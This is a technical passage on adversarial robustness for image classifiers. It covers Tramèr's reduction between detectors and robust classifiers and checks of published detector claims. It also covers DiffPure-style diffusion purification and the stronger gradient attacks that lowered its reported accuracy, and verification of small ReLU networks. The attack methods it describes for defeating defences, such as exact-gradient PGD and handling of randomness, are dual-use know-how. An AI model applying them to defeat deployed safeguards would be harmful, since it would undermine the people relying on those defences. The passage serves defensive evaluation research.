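The toy detector from the first section rejects scores between −0.05 and 0.05. For the image that scores 0.1, it accepts no misclassified image within ε = 0.03. An attacker who changes each pixel by 0.015 can lower the score to 0.04, which the detector rejects. From there, further changes of up to 0.015 per pixel can take the score anywhere from −0.02 to 0.10. The detector accepts only the images in this range that score above 0.05, and it labels them all "edge", so the classifier outputs "edge".

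Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Two errors cannot turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message, such as 000 for 001. In the theorem, clean inputs correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to the errors.

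Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.2. A detector with 99% clean accuracy therefore cannot exceed 19% at a distance of 0.4. (Tramèr's text puts the limit for detectors at half the classifier's distance, but the theorem supports it only at twice that distance.)

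### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any other input within ε/2 of it a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. If this detector accepted an altered input x̂, at distance ε from the original input x, under a wrong label, then every input within ε/2 of x̂ would have that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always correct, so the detector cannot accept x̂ under a wrong label.

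Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint, which some measures don't provide. The three-bit code is a counterexample, because its receiver can correct up to 1.5 errors (in practice, one) but cannot detect three, which turn 000 into 111. This problem doesn't arise for continuous pixel values under the usual norms.

The converse also lowers clean accuracy. The plain toy classifier is robust at 0.02 on the image that scores 0.1. The detector built from it rejects scores within about 0.08 of zero, which stops an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.04. But it also rejects the clean image that scores 0.04, which the plain classifier labels correctly. In general, the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. Applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the converse would give a detector for 16/255 with 73.71%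 clean accuracy, 20 points below the model's own.

### The check in numbers

Papers on detectors rarely report robust accuracy with detection, but Tramèr gives a lower bound that uses figures they often do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − false-negative rate − clean error.

All the figures must come from the same dataset and threshold, and the false-negative rate must come from attacks at the claimed distance. The bound is pessimistic because it counts an image twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. The reader then compares the result with that of the best known classifier at half the distance in the same norm.

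Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 whose classifier had 5% clean error. Against adaptive attacks up to an l2 distance of 4, it missed at most 19% of adversarial examples and flagged at most 20% of clean images. Those figures imply a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56% at a distance of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. Either the detector implied an enormous advance in classification, which its designers had not mentioned, or a better attack would break it. Tramèr thought the second much more likely. For the same detector on MNIST, the claimed distance was 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

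### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table gives five of the comparisons. Three are for detectors described in the previous section, by Feinman, by Xu, and by Hendrycks and Gimpel. The other two are for 2019 designs by Li and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues.

| Detector | Dataset and claimed distance | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
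|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, l2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, l-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

"Breakthrough" is too strong for some of the twelve detectors. Three exceeded the best classifier by only two to seven points, though the other nine did so by at least 11 points on at least one dataset. Tramèr also chose detectors whose published figures were easy to convert, and treated results against fixed attacks as claims about all attacks, which some designers may not have intended. But a defender who relies on a detector against a capable attacker needs the stronger claim to be true.

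Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, but *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports that other researchers had already fooled it in 2019.

### The same check with newer models

Li and colleagues' claim of 80% at 26/255 is still out of reach, although classifiers have improved since 2022. It requires a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 13/255. The highest figure in Bunzel's list of CIFAR-10 models is 75.28% at 8/255, and an adaptive attack later lowered it. None of those models can do better at 13/255, because a larger distance only gives the attacker more options.

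The published figures are not enough to check the claim for Raghuram and colleagues' detector. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 classifiers at an l2 distance of 0.5, where *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 84.86% robust accuracy. Accuracy at a distance of 2 must be lower, but it could be above or below 56%. Someone would have to attack a current model at that distance to find out.

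The check can also make a disappointing result more believable. The verifier network from the previous section missed 61.2% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 5% false positives and 6.6% clean error. Its robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 27.2%, which is well within what classifiers achieve at 4/255. But the best classifiers have more than 70% robust accuracy even at 8/255, without rejecting any inputs.

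Some newer detection claims need converting before they can be compared with a classifier's accuracy. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), adding a detector raised the robust accuracy of one classifier from 55.88% to 83.08%, and that of a much weaker one from 6.84% to 77.44%. The formula used to predict these results counts an attacked image as safe if the classifier is right or the detector fires. It deducts nothing for rejected clean images, so a reader would have to make that deduction.

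Other claims fail a simpler test, which is that true robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker is allowed a larger distance, because every alteration within the smaller distance is still available. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) reports a detector with 99.2% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255 (about 0.031), both with 5% false positives. The attack at 8/255 must have missed adversarial examples that the attack at 0.01 found. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with detection accuracy of 95.8% at 2/255 and 99.4% at 4/255. It explains that smaller changes are harder to detect. That may be true of the attacks it tried, but a competent attacker allowed 4/255 would then choose smaller changes.

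### Certified detectors

A certified detector comes with a proof that no alteration within ε can make it accept a wrong label. One design gives the network an extra "abstain" class. The proof must then show that, for every x′ within ε of x, either the correct label or "abstain" scores higher than every wrong label.

Certified defences allow a clearer comparison of detection and classification, because their robustness is proved and doesn't depend on whether an attack was strong enough. Tramèr compared the certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues, both for CIFAR-10. The detector had 37% certified accuracy at 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 32% and 33%. These results are close to what the theorem predicts if the two tasks are equally advanced, but there are only two comparisons.

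Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) later improved the detectors in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* by giving the network several abstain classes. They had to adjust the training so that the network would use all of them. This approach achieved a better balance between clean and certified accuracy.

The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) works with an existing classifier. Training that classifier for robustness improved detection without changing the detector, as expected from the converse. The paper's certified percentages are shares of the successful attacks tested, so they cannot be compared with the certified accuracies above, which cover every alteration within the distance.

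### What a rejection costs

Tramèr's measure does not penalise a detector for rejecting an altered input, however small the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this can make a poor detector look good. Raghuram also led the work on the detector with the 56% claim. The paper's example is CCAT, a defence that on MNIST rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy with detection at an l-infinity distance of 0.4. Yet for 99.30% of test images, CCAT rejected at least one alteration no larger than 0.02, so ordinary camera noise might set off such a detector.

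They therefore count a rejection as an error if the alteration is smaller than a chosen fraction of ε. Setting the fraction to zero gives Tramèr's measure, and setting it to one gives ordinary robust accuracy, because rejection then never helps. They also generalise Tramèr's converse. For example, suppose every clean image is at least 0.75ε from the nearest input with a different label. A detector that rejects every input within 0.25ε of one with a different label will correctly label all alterations up to 0.5ε, and will either reject or correctly label larger ones up to ε.

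Their practical version uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to look for a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. It searches only within 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, because a wider search would reject more than about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right. Under adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with detection was 57.1% at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for the best older method. At 16/255 it was 21.9%, compared with 15.1%. These claims pass Tramèr's check comfortably and suggest that rejection brings a modest gain when the defender limits false alarms.

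### Where the theorem does not apply

The classifier in the theorem has to search a ball of images for one that the detector accepts, and nobody can do this reliably with a deep network. The converse has the same difficulty. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether any input within a given distance gets a different label is NP-complete for a common kind of network, so no known method is fast in every case. Approximations may be good enough for small networks. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, a pool of seven ordinary attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest change of label by only 2% to 5% on average.

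A sceptic could therefore object that a good detector implies only a useless classifier. Tramèr replies that the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and that robust classifiers seem to be held back by a shortage of data, not of computing power. The second point is less clear now than it was in 2022, because synthetic images have let developers use computing power in place of new photographs. But they use that power in training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses it on each answer. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) reports that Croce and others tested several defences that use extra computing power on each answer in 2022, and found none that improved on ordinary robust models. The check therefore gives good reason to suspect a detector, but does not prove that it fails.

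*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) avoids the theorem's assumption that the model is fixed before the attack. Its defence adjusts the model to the unlabelled test images, including altered ones, and can also reject inputs. It reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the best ordinary classifier had 66.6%. It suits a defender who receives inputs in batches and can retrain for each batch.

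The proof also fails for adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality. If an image of 32 by 32 pixels has one patch of 25 pixels in its top left corner and another in its bottom right, the smallest square that covers both is the whole image. Their combined size is therefore 1,024 pixels, far more than the sum of their separate sizes. As a result, a detector that stops every small patch does not imply that a robust classifier exists.

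A detector may also be useful against an attacker who cannot find every alteration that fools the classifier. The theorem covers all alterations within ε, including those the attacker would never discover. A query-history detector like Lee and colleagues' tries to stop the attacker from learning enough to find one that works, so it can succeed even if the classifier is easy to fool. Tramèr's check does not apply to this kind of claim, but the defender must be confident that the attacker has no copy of the model.

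Gluch and colleagues study attackers who may send any input, not just altered copies of clean ones, when both sides have limited computing power. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this case, but they prove a counterpart for classification. For any task that a modest amount of computation can learn, either a defence exists or a single attack fools every defender who has far fewer resources than the attacker. Their defence flags an input when two models disagree about its label, which reveals an error because an input has only one correct label. That reasoning fails when a question has many valid answers. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of the work, constructs such a task, where a defender can answer altered inputs correctly but, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, cannot detect them.

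## Reconstructing the input before classifying it

A defender can also run every input through a repair stage, or purifier, before classifying it. The aim is to classify altered inputs correctly without having to detect them. The classifier does not change, and one purifier can serve several classifiers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, trained a purifier on attacks against one image classifier, and it worked about as well with two others as purifiers trained for those two.

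The best-known method, DiffPure, had about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its designers' tests in 2022. Better attacks have since cut this to between 42% and 51%, far below the accuracy of the best adversarially trained models. DiffPure is more robust than those models to kinds of alteration they were not trained on, but it is slow and can change what a picture shows.

### Filters, autoencoders and generated images

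The simplest purifiers are ordinary image-processing operations. A mean filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, and JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice. Both work only if the attack lies in detail that the classifier doesn't need. In the toy example, the left pixels exceed the right ones by a total of 0.2 in the clean image and 0.08 in the altered one. A blur that mixes each pixel with a quarter of its horizontal neighbour halves these totals to 0.1 and 0.04, so it weakens the edge by the same proportion as the attacker's change.

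JPEG compression seemed an effective defence until researchers wrote a differentiable version and used its gradients to craft attacks. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed JPEG in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 71.02%, but 400 steps of PGD at an l-infinity radius of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

An autoencoder learns which details to discard as it compresses an image into a much shorter description and rebuilds the image from that. Meng trained MagNet's autoencoders only on clean images, so that their output would resemble clean images even when the input did not. MagNet also picked one of several autoencoders at random, to stop attackers from preparing for a particular one.

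Choosing a purifier at random gives little protection if the same altered image gets past all of them. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one purifier and tried the resulting images on others, including a mean filter, JPEG and DiffPure. With a perturbation size of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The classifier was the same throughout, so the purifier was the only part the attacker didn't know.

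Defense-GAN, from 2018, replaces the input with an image from a generator, a network G that turns a list of numbers v into a picture. It works as follows:

1. Start from several random lists v.
2. Adjust each by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between G(v) and the input x′.
3. Classify the closest G(v) instead of x′.

The classifier then sees only pictures that the generator can produce, but it can misclassify those too. Athalye and colleagues found generated digits that looked like the original and still fooled the classifier, so even a perfect search for the nearest picture would not have removed the attack. Defense-GAN's search was imperfect and disturbed these digits, and the researchers' attack on the whole system succeeded only 45% of the time. A better generator did not solve the problem. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which introduced DiffPure, tested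 a similar search with StyleGAN2, a strong generator of faces. After reconstruction, a classifier that detects glasses was 97.76% accurate on clean faces but 10.80% accurate under attack at an l-infinity radius of 16/255.

### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise from them in many small steps. DiffPure first adds enough random noise to an image to drown out the attack, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The noising step is

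x_t = √a_t · x′ + √(1 − a_t) · z,

where z is random noise with variance 1 and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t rises. Generating a picture from scratch usually takes 1,000 steps. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes only to t = 100, where a_t is about 0.90 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. These models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so the noise is about five times as large as the biggest change allowed at 8/255.

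The reverse process then runs from t down to 0. In its common step-by-step form, each step computes

x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − a_t) · n(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z.

Here n is a neural network's estimate of the noise in x_t, β_t is the variance of the noise that step t originally added, and σ_t sets how much fresh noise goes back in. The classifier receives x_0. The diffusion model needs no training on attacks, so a defender can download an existing one if it suits the images.

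*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* proves that adding noise steadily brings the distribution of altered images closer to that of clean ones. It also gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. But Li and colleagues point out that this limit is always larger than the attacker's change, so it does not prove that purification removes any of that change.

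### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the content. The DiffPure paper includes a one-number case with an exact solution, which shows why. Suppose that number varies across clean images with variance s². On average, the purified value keeps this share of any change to the input:

a_t · s² / (1 − a_t + a_t · s²).

The table applies the formula to a feature that varies a lot between clean images (s² = 1) and one that hardly varies (s² = 0.01).

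| Noising steps | Share of a change that survives, s² = 1 | Share that survives, s² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 45% |
| 100 | 90% | 8% |
| 300 | 39% | 0.6% |

At 100 steps, the purifier removes most changes that would make an image unlike any clean one and keeps most ordinary variation, whether or not an attacker caused it. If an attacker alters features that vary a lot in clean images, 90% of the alteration remains, and the noise needed to remove it would also remove the real content.

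The best amount of noise also depends on the attack used to choose it. In DiffPure's original tests, robust accuracy against norm-bounded attacks peaked at 75 or 100 steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy kept rising until about 200 steps, while clean accuracy fell throughout. A defender who tunes the noise against a weak attack may therefore add too little. Another method, SSNI, uses the diffusion model's output to choose a noise level for each input, according to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026). SSNI was among the purifiers that Wang and colleagues attacked.

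### DiffPure under stronger attacks

In its first tests, DiffPure outperformed adversarially trained models with the same architecture and no extra data. Three other groups have since tested it, most recently Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

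| Test | Classifier | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Original, 2022 | WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack | adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps | shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps | shortened purifier | 51.13% |
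| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps | exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | automated PGD, 100 steps | exact | 42.75% |

Each group tested about 500 images, so each result has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. The differences among the later results are therefore uncertain, but the drop from 71% is clear. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.93% in the original test with AutoAttack and 38.71% in Lee and Kim's test with 20 steps of PGD. Du and colleagues reduced it to 22% with 50 steps and exact gradients, though they tested only 100 images.

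Later measurements came much closer to the original claim for l2 attacks. The original figure was 78.58% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier and a radius of 0.5. Lee and Kim measured 79.45% with PGD, and Du and colleagues measured 77.65% with PGD and exact gradients.

DiffPure also has an advantage when the defender does not know which norm the attacker will use. Li and colleagues compared it with a model adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks, using a WideResNet-70-16 for both.

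| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 70.72% | 42.2% |
| l2, 1 | 28.98% | 60.8% |
| l1, 12 | 8.48% | 44.3% |

They tested the trained model with AutoAttack and tested DiffPure with PGD, which they had found to be the stronger attack on purifiers that use randomness. Their own purifier, ADBM, is the same kind of diffusion model trained further on altered images. It scored 47.7%, 63.3% and 49.6% on the three attacks.

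### Why the first tests were misleading

DiffPure runs its network about 100 times on each CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who differentiates through the whole chain in the ordinary way has to keep all the intermediate results in memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that just five steps can take 25 GB with one model for 256-by-256-pixel images.

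DiffPure avoids this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the chain. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim measured the effect by keeping PGD as the attack and changing only how the gradient was computed. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% when they differentiated directly through a purifier with fewer denoising steps. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which here computed the gradient as if the purifier left its input unchanged, made the attack even weaker, with robust accuracy at 81.45%, because DiffPure replaces much of an image's detail.

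A standard check for gradient masking did not reveal the problem. DiffPure's accuracy was 85.42% under the black-box Square Attack, well above the 70.64% under AutoAttack, and its designers took this as evidence that the gradients were sound.

Du and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, obtained exact gradients by a method called checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
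2. Go back to the last step, recompute it from the saved image and noise, and find its gradient.
3. Discard the working, move back one step and repeat, multiplying the gradients together along the way.

This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. It made the most difference for the longest chain Du and colleagues tested, a purifier that makes 1,500 small adjustments to each image. The purifier's robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under exact gradients.

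Testing a purifier that itself uses gradient descent, such as Defense-GAN, takes extra care. *TARO* (2026) explains that software may by default treat the purifier's own gradients as constants. An attack computed this way ignores how those gradients depend on the input, so it is not a true white-box attack.

An attack that uses exact gradients can still make a purifier look more robust than it is if it runs for too few steps. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on full-size web pages shown to AI agents. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, though with only 20 pages the true drop could be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

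### Counting successes when the defence is random

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so attackers average the gradient, usually over 20 runs at each step. The rule for counting successes can greatly change the result. Counting an attack as successful if it works once in many tries makes it look too strong. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues repeated the attack, averaged the classifier's output over 50 runs for each image, and got 61.57%.

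The right rule depends on how the system will run. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier in 20% of runs. An attacker who can send it ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. A system that averages 50 runs before answering would almost always resist the image, but each answer would take 50 times as much computation.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that randomness is the main reason these purifiers resist attack. It tested an attacker who also knows the random draws, and concluded that the purifiers mostly hide the effective directions of attack and do little to remove the alteration. A threat model can legitimately treat fresh noise as secret, so robustness that depends on it is still valid, provided the defender does not reuse the noise or let an attacker predict it.

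Weak attacks can exaggerate the benefit of randomness. In the original tests, a version of DiffPure with no randomness in the reverse process had 39.86% robust accuracy, 31 points below the random version. When Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with exact gradients, robust accuracy was 41.21% without randomness and 45.83% with it.

### Does realistic compression help?

Räber and colleagues asked whether compression is a better defence when the rebuilt images look realistic. A codec is a program that compresses and rebuilds images. Ordinary codecs leave blur and blocks that a classifier rarely saw in training, while realistic ones fill in plausible detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree. Their main comparison put CRDR, a codec with an adjustable level of realism, in front of a ResNet-50. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under white-box PGD at 4/255.

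| Realism | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46.14% | 16.24% | 8.24% | 7.68% |
| High | 62.02% | 36.10% | 20.84% | 19.22% |

Only part of the difference comes from clean accuracy. After 400 steps, robust accuracy is 31% of clean accuracy at high realism and 17% at low realism.

Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the remaining robustness. Accuracy at high realism falls to 1.30% when the radius grows to 16/255, as expected if the attack works. White-box PGD was also stronger than attacks that replaced the codec's gradient with a simpler one. A different codec, Hyperprior, did show masking in the same tests. Its accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD, but only 0.98% when the attackers trained another network to imitate it and used that network's gradient.

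They also measured how much the loss varies near an attacked image. The variation was about the same at low and high realism, but roughly six times that of the classifier alone. Both settings therefore probably mask gradients to some extent, and realism does not seem to make the masking worse. The case for realism is reasonable, but a stronger attack could still narrow the gap.

The remaining robustness is modest. Räber and colleagues describe CRDR as comparable to diffusion purifiers based on its 35.88% accuracy after ten PGD steps, but its accuracy falls to 19.22% after 400 steps. By comparison, RobustBench lists 29.22% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019.

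### Time per input

On an Nvidia V100 processor, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it. For ImageNet, where DiffPure uses 150 steps, the times were 0.062 and 17.14 seconds. A service using DiffPure to classify a million CIFAR-10-sized images a day would need about 122 of these processors running continuously.

Most of these steps may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues used DDIM, which runs the reverse process in fewer, larger steps. With a single reverse step, DiffPure had 92.3% clean and 43.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as with five. If time is proportional to the number of steps, the service would need only about two processors.

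Lee and Kim's improved defence purifies each image eight times in a row and combines ten such runs, which takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion network for CIFAR-10. It raised robust accuracy from 46.84% to 55.82% with the smaller classifier. Räber and colleagues found that the defence took over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. They also note that Lee and Kim did not design a new attack for their defence, so the 55.82% may be too high.

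### When the repair invents content

A generative purifier can produce an image that is plausible but inaccurate. This matters most in medicine. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), for example, cites a study of DiffPure on images of metastatic tissue.

The one-number example shows how a purifier could erase signs of disease from a scan. Suppose a diffusion model has learned from mostly healthy scans, and a small lesion makes one patch brighter by 0.5. If that patch hardly varies between healthy scans (s² = 0.01), purification with 100 steps keeps 8% of the difference, so the patch ends up only 0.04 brighter on average. The purifier treats the lesion as it would treat an attack. It can also add a structure that the patient doesn't have. In either case, the result may still look like a realistic scan.

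Average accuracy can hide such errors. If 1% of scans show a rare disease and the purifier erases the signs of it from every one, clean accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. A hospital would have to measure accuracy separately for each important finding, with the purifier running. It should also keep the original scan for the doctor to read and use the purified copy only for the classifier.

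The purifier's training images also affect accuracy. Du and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on photographs of food as a purifier for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 82.75% and robust accuracy was 7.65%, compared with 90.79% and 35.48% for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

Keeping the purified image close to the input preserves the attack as well as the content. GDMP does this by steering each denoising step towards the input. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with two measures of closeness. Without steering, it had 87.70% clean and 38.44% robust accuracy. Steering by squared pixel differences changed these to 89.96% and 24.06%, and steering by structural similarity changed them to 93.75% and 6.88%. Under the BPDA attack, the three versions had almost the same robust accuracy, so a defender who relied on BPDA would have chosen the version that best preserved the image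 and lost most of the protection.

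## Proving that a trained network is stable

Better attacks keep lowering the measured accuracy of purifiers, detectors and robustly trained models, but they cannot overturn a correct proof of stability. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The best verifiers now resolve more than 90% of the queries in their main competition, but most of the networks tested there are far smaller than the leading robust models. A proof about a network's mathematical formula may also not hold when a computer runs the network.

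### The query and a network to try it on

A verification query has four parts: a network, a region of inputs, a property that should hold throughout the region, and a time limit. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, uses this format (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For robustness, the region is the perturbation set S(x), and the property is that the correct label scores higher than every other label.

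The following network is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

m = h1 + h2 − 0.5

ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. The output m is the margin, meaning the correct label's score minus the only other label's score, so the network classifies the input correctly as long as m is above zero. At the point (1, 0.5), both hidden neurons equal 0.5 and the margin is 0.5. The verifier has, say, 100 seconds to determine whether m stays above zero when an attacker can change each input by up to ε.

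### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one layer at a time. At ε = 0.1, x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible value of x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and that of x1 + x2 − 1 is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves that the answer is stable.

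At ε = 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.1 for each neuron and a lower bound of −0.3 for the margin. This negative bound proves nothing, because the margin itself may never fall below zero, and in this case it doesn't.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. Interval bounds are sound but not complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an ordinary attack can be seen as complete but not sound. A tester who reports "stable" whenever the attack finds nothing will report every stable input as stable, but also some unstable ones.

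### Linear bounds

Interval bounds fail at 0.2 because they treat the two neurons separately. The bound for h1 uses x2 = 0.7 and the bound for h2 uses x2 = 0.3, but x2 can't have both values at once.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the formula in terms of x1 and x2 for as long as possible. At ε = 0.2, both ReLUs receive at least 0.1, so they pass their inputs on unchanged, and

m = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5 = 2x1 − 1.5.

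The two x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at least 0.8, the margin is at least 0.1, and the answer is stable.

A ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative is called unstable, and no single straight line matches it. At ε = 0.3, both ReLUs in the example are unstable, with inputs between −0.1 and 1.1. The verifier then traps each one between two lines:

αa ≤ h ≤ (11/12)(a + 0.1),

where a is the ReLU's input and α can be any number from 0 to 1. This step is called linear relaxation. The choice of α matters a good deal. With α = 0, the margin's lower bound is −0.5, and with α = 1 it is −0.1.

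No choice of α can bring the bound above zero, because the property is false at this radius. At the point (0.7, 0.5), both hidden neurons equal 0.2 and the margin is −0.1. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once.

| ε | Interval lower bound | Best linear lower bound | True minimum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | stable |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | stable, but interval bounds cannot prove it |
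| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | counterexample at (0.7, 0.5) |

Linear bounds match the true minimum here only because the network is so simple. In deep networks, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer, and the bounds often become too loose to prove that the network is stable.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the query into smaller ones and bounds each separately. It drops each smaller query that its bound resolves and splits the rest again.

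Splitting the input range can make the interval bounds tight enough to prove stability at ε = 0.2. If the verifier cuts the range of x2 into equal strips, the margin's lower bound in each strip is at least 0.1 minus the strip's width. Two strips give −0.1, four give 0, and eight give 0.05, which completes the proof. Splitting works well when the network has few inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers just once would produce 2^3072 pieces.

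Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on unstable neurons instead. In one branch the ReLU is on, so h = a, and in the other it is off, so h = 0. As an example, take the claim that the margin of the small network never reaches 1.12 at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds only show that it is at most 1.7, and linear bounds that it is at most 1.15. Splitting both neurons gives these cases:

- If both are on, m = 2x1 − 1.5, which is at most 1.1.
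- If only one is on, that neuron is at most 1.1, so m is at most 0.6.
- Both cannot be off, because their inputs add up to 2x1 − 1, which is at least 0.4.

The claim is therefore true. A network with n unstable neurons can have up to 2^n cases, so the running time depends on how early the bounds can rule out whole groups of them.

The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. The alpha in its name refers to the slopes α, which it adjusts by gradient ascent to get the best bound. The beta refers to a way of using the information gained from a split. Suppose the first neuron is on and the second is off, which means that 1 − x1 − x2 is not negative. Adding this quantity to x1 − x2 can only raise it, so

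x1 − x2 ≤ (x1 − x2) + (1 − x1 − x2) = 1 − 2x2 ≤ 0.6.

Without the split, the best bound on x1 − x2 was 1.1. Here the verifier added the split condition once, but in general it adds β times the condition and searches for the best β, as it does for α.

### Solvers, and why no method is always fast

Verifiers can also hand the query to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming describes each unstable ReLU with an extra variable z that must be 0 or 1. For the ReLUs in the example at ε = 0.3, the constraints are

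h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ a + 0.1(1 − z), h ≤ 1.1z.

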